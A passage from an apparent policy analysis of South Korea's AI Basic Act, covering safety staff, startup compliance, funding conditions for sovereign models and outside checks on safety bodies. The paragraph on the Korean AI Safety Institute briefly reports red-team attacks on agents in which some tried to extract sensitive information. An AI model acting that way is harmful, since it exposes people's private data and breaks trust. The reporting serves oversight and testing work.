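The Act may also have prevented cuts to safety staff that outsiders would not notice. Meta dissolved its responsible AI team in November 2023, and in May 2024 OpenAI announced the end of its team on the safety of future superintelligent systems. Research cited by SPRi found that frequent reorganisations and a lack of authority were among the main obstacles for companies' AI ethics staff. A Korean company with high-impact AI can still reorganise its safety staff, but since January 2026 it has needed someone to manage the risks and keep the records.

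### Startups and the ministry's help desk

Smaller companies had done much less by the time the Act took effect. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, reports that 98 per cent of the 101 AI startups surveyed by the Startup Alliance had no system for complying with the Act. Nearly half said they were unfamiliar with its details.

The companies answered in December 2025, so some may have been waiting for the final decree. The wording of the question also matters, because Mok describes companies without a compliance system, while the other account of the survey describes ones that felt unready. A startup that only needs to label images might feel ready without a system, and one with a detailed system might still worry that MSIT will reject it.

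The sample is also small. Even if the Startup Alliance had chosen the companies at random, the true share with a system could have been as high as about 7 per cent. The alliance also had a position in the debate, since its co-head, Lim Jung-wook, asked publicly why Korea had to be the first to do this. The result is good evidence that few startups had prepared, but weak evidence about safety. A five-person company with a photo-editing app does not need a safety committee, but one that screens job applicants needs a risk plan and a named overseer. In a new survey, researchers could ask companies with high-impact AI whether anyone outside the product team can stop a launch.

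Startups unsure whether a system counts as high-impact also have to allow for delay. According to Mok, MSIT has 30 days to confirm a system's status and can extend this by up to 30 more. A company that files on 4 January 2027 might wait until 5 March. The possible wait gives startups a reason to use the ministry's help desk first.

Almost half of the online enquiries the help desk had received by late September were about transparency, which rarely involves a safety body. Some of the others may have been about risk plans or overseers, but the number of enquiries cannot show whether any company gave anyone more power afterwards.

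### Safety conditions in the sovereign model programme

The government could also influence developers through funding. Its sovereign AI programme supports the development of Korean foundation models, large models that developers can adapt for many uses. In September, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the ministry was preparing a further project on frontier models, according to iNews24. He called for effective safeguards but announced no safety conditions for companies that receive support.

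The summary of the government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 shows no clear sign of one either. It lists securing AI models as one of 12 strategic fields, and none of the 12 titles mentions safety. However, the programme's contracts or evaluation criteria may contain conditions that the plan leaves out.

Such a condition could be much stronger than the Act's penalties. The state could, for example, promise a developer computing time worth 50 billion won and hold back half until a mid-year evaluation. If the contract required a satisfactory safety test before releasing that half, a bad result would put 25 billion won at risk, more than 800 times the Act's maximum fine. The contract could also require the developer to name a safety officer who must approve each version. Unlike Article 32, the condition could cover models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the ministry could introduce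 it without waiting for parliament.

The Korean AI Safety Institute would be the obvious body to run the tests. It built a social network for AI agents and ran attacks on five Korean and foreign models there, according to an October article for the news agency Newspim by Ha Min-hoe, a consultant. The agents did not act as a group, but the institute found attempts to extract sensitive information. Ha does not name the models, so it is unclear whether any came from the sovereign programme. The institute and Singapore have also jointly tested agents on tasks such as payments. In June, the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI to share methods for evaluating high-risk uses and to develop tests suited to Korean language and society, Seoul Shinmun reported.

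Some developers would probably resist new conditions. At a government seminar on 1 October, Kim Sung-hoon, who heads the AI company Upstage, said that Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself and consider slowing down afterwards, iNews24 reported. He feared that if Korea alone slowed down, it would become permanently dependent on foreign companies. But developers can run safety tests while they train a model, so required tests need not slow them much unless the results are bad. At the same seminar, Choi Dae-seon of Soongsil University argued that the Act's rules for high-impact AI and high-compute AI do not address the risks of frontier models well enough. Contract conditions could cover part of that gap, but only for developers that want state support.

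### How an outsider could recognise a gain in authority

Companies' safety promises are hard to check from outside. A September column in Seoul Shinmun pointed out that no common procedure exists for verifying them, and that companies decide who evaluates their AI and how much the evaluators can see. Outsiders therefore have to look for changes that a company would be unlikely to make just for show.

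A body's written rules are the easiest place to start looking for a change in its formal authority. The body has gained authority if a word such as "advise" or "support" has become "approve", or if it can now take a dispute to the board without a manager's permission. For example, if a 2027 version of Naver's framework let the AI Safety Center hold back a launch until the board's committee had met, the centre would have gained formal authority even if it never used the power.

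A delayed or refused release is stronger evidence if the safety body caused it. Companies also postpone products because they are unfinished or because a competitor has launched something better, and may prefer to describe these delays as caution. An annual report could help by giving numbers. If a company reported that its safety body had reviewed 60 services, required changes to 14, delayed three and refused one, readers could ask how much the delays had cost the company and whether the product teams had objected. A report of 60 reviews and no delays would be harder to interpret, because the safety body might have been weak or the teams might have fixed every problem early.

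Board records can show whether directors had a real choice about releasing a service. Korean listed companies' annual reports list the main items their boards consider. An outsider could compare the date Naver's risk management committee discussed a service with the service's launch date. If the committee first discussed the service after launch, it did not decide on the release.

A named signatory on a submission to MSIT would show who takes responsibility for a safety assessment. The company or the ministry would have to disclose the name for covered AI, while the overseer's name is already public for high-impact AI. Journalists could check whether that person works for the head of product, and whether they still hold the post a few months after suspending a service.

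Near misses would reveal even more, since they include cases in which someone stopped an AI before it did harm. Ha proposes that the law let companies share them without fear of punishment, as in aviation, and that it extend incident reporting to AI agents. If the reports recorded who stepped in and how long it took to get permission, outsiders could see whether safety staff could act on their own.
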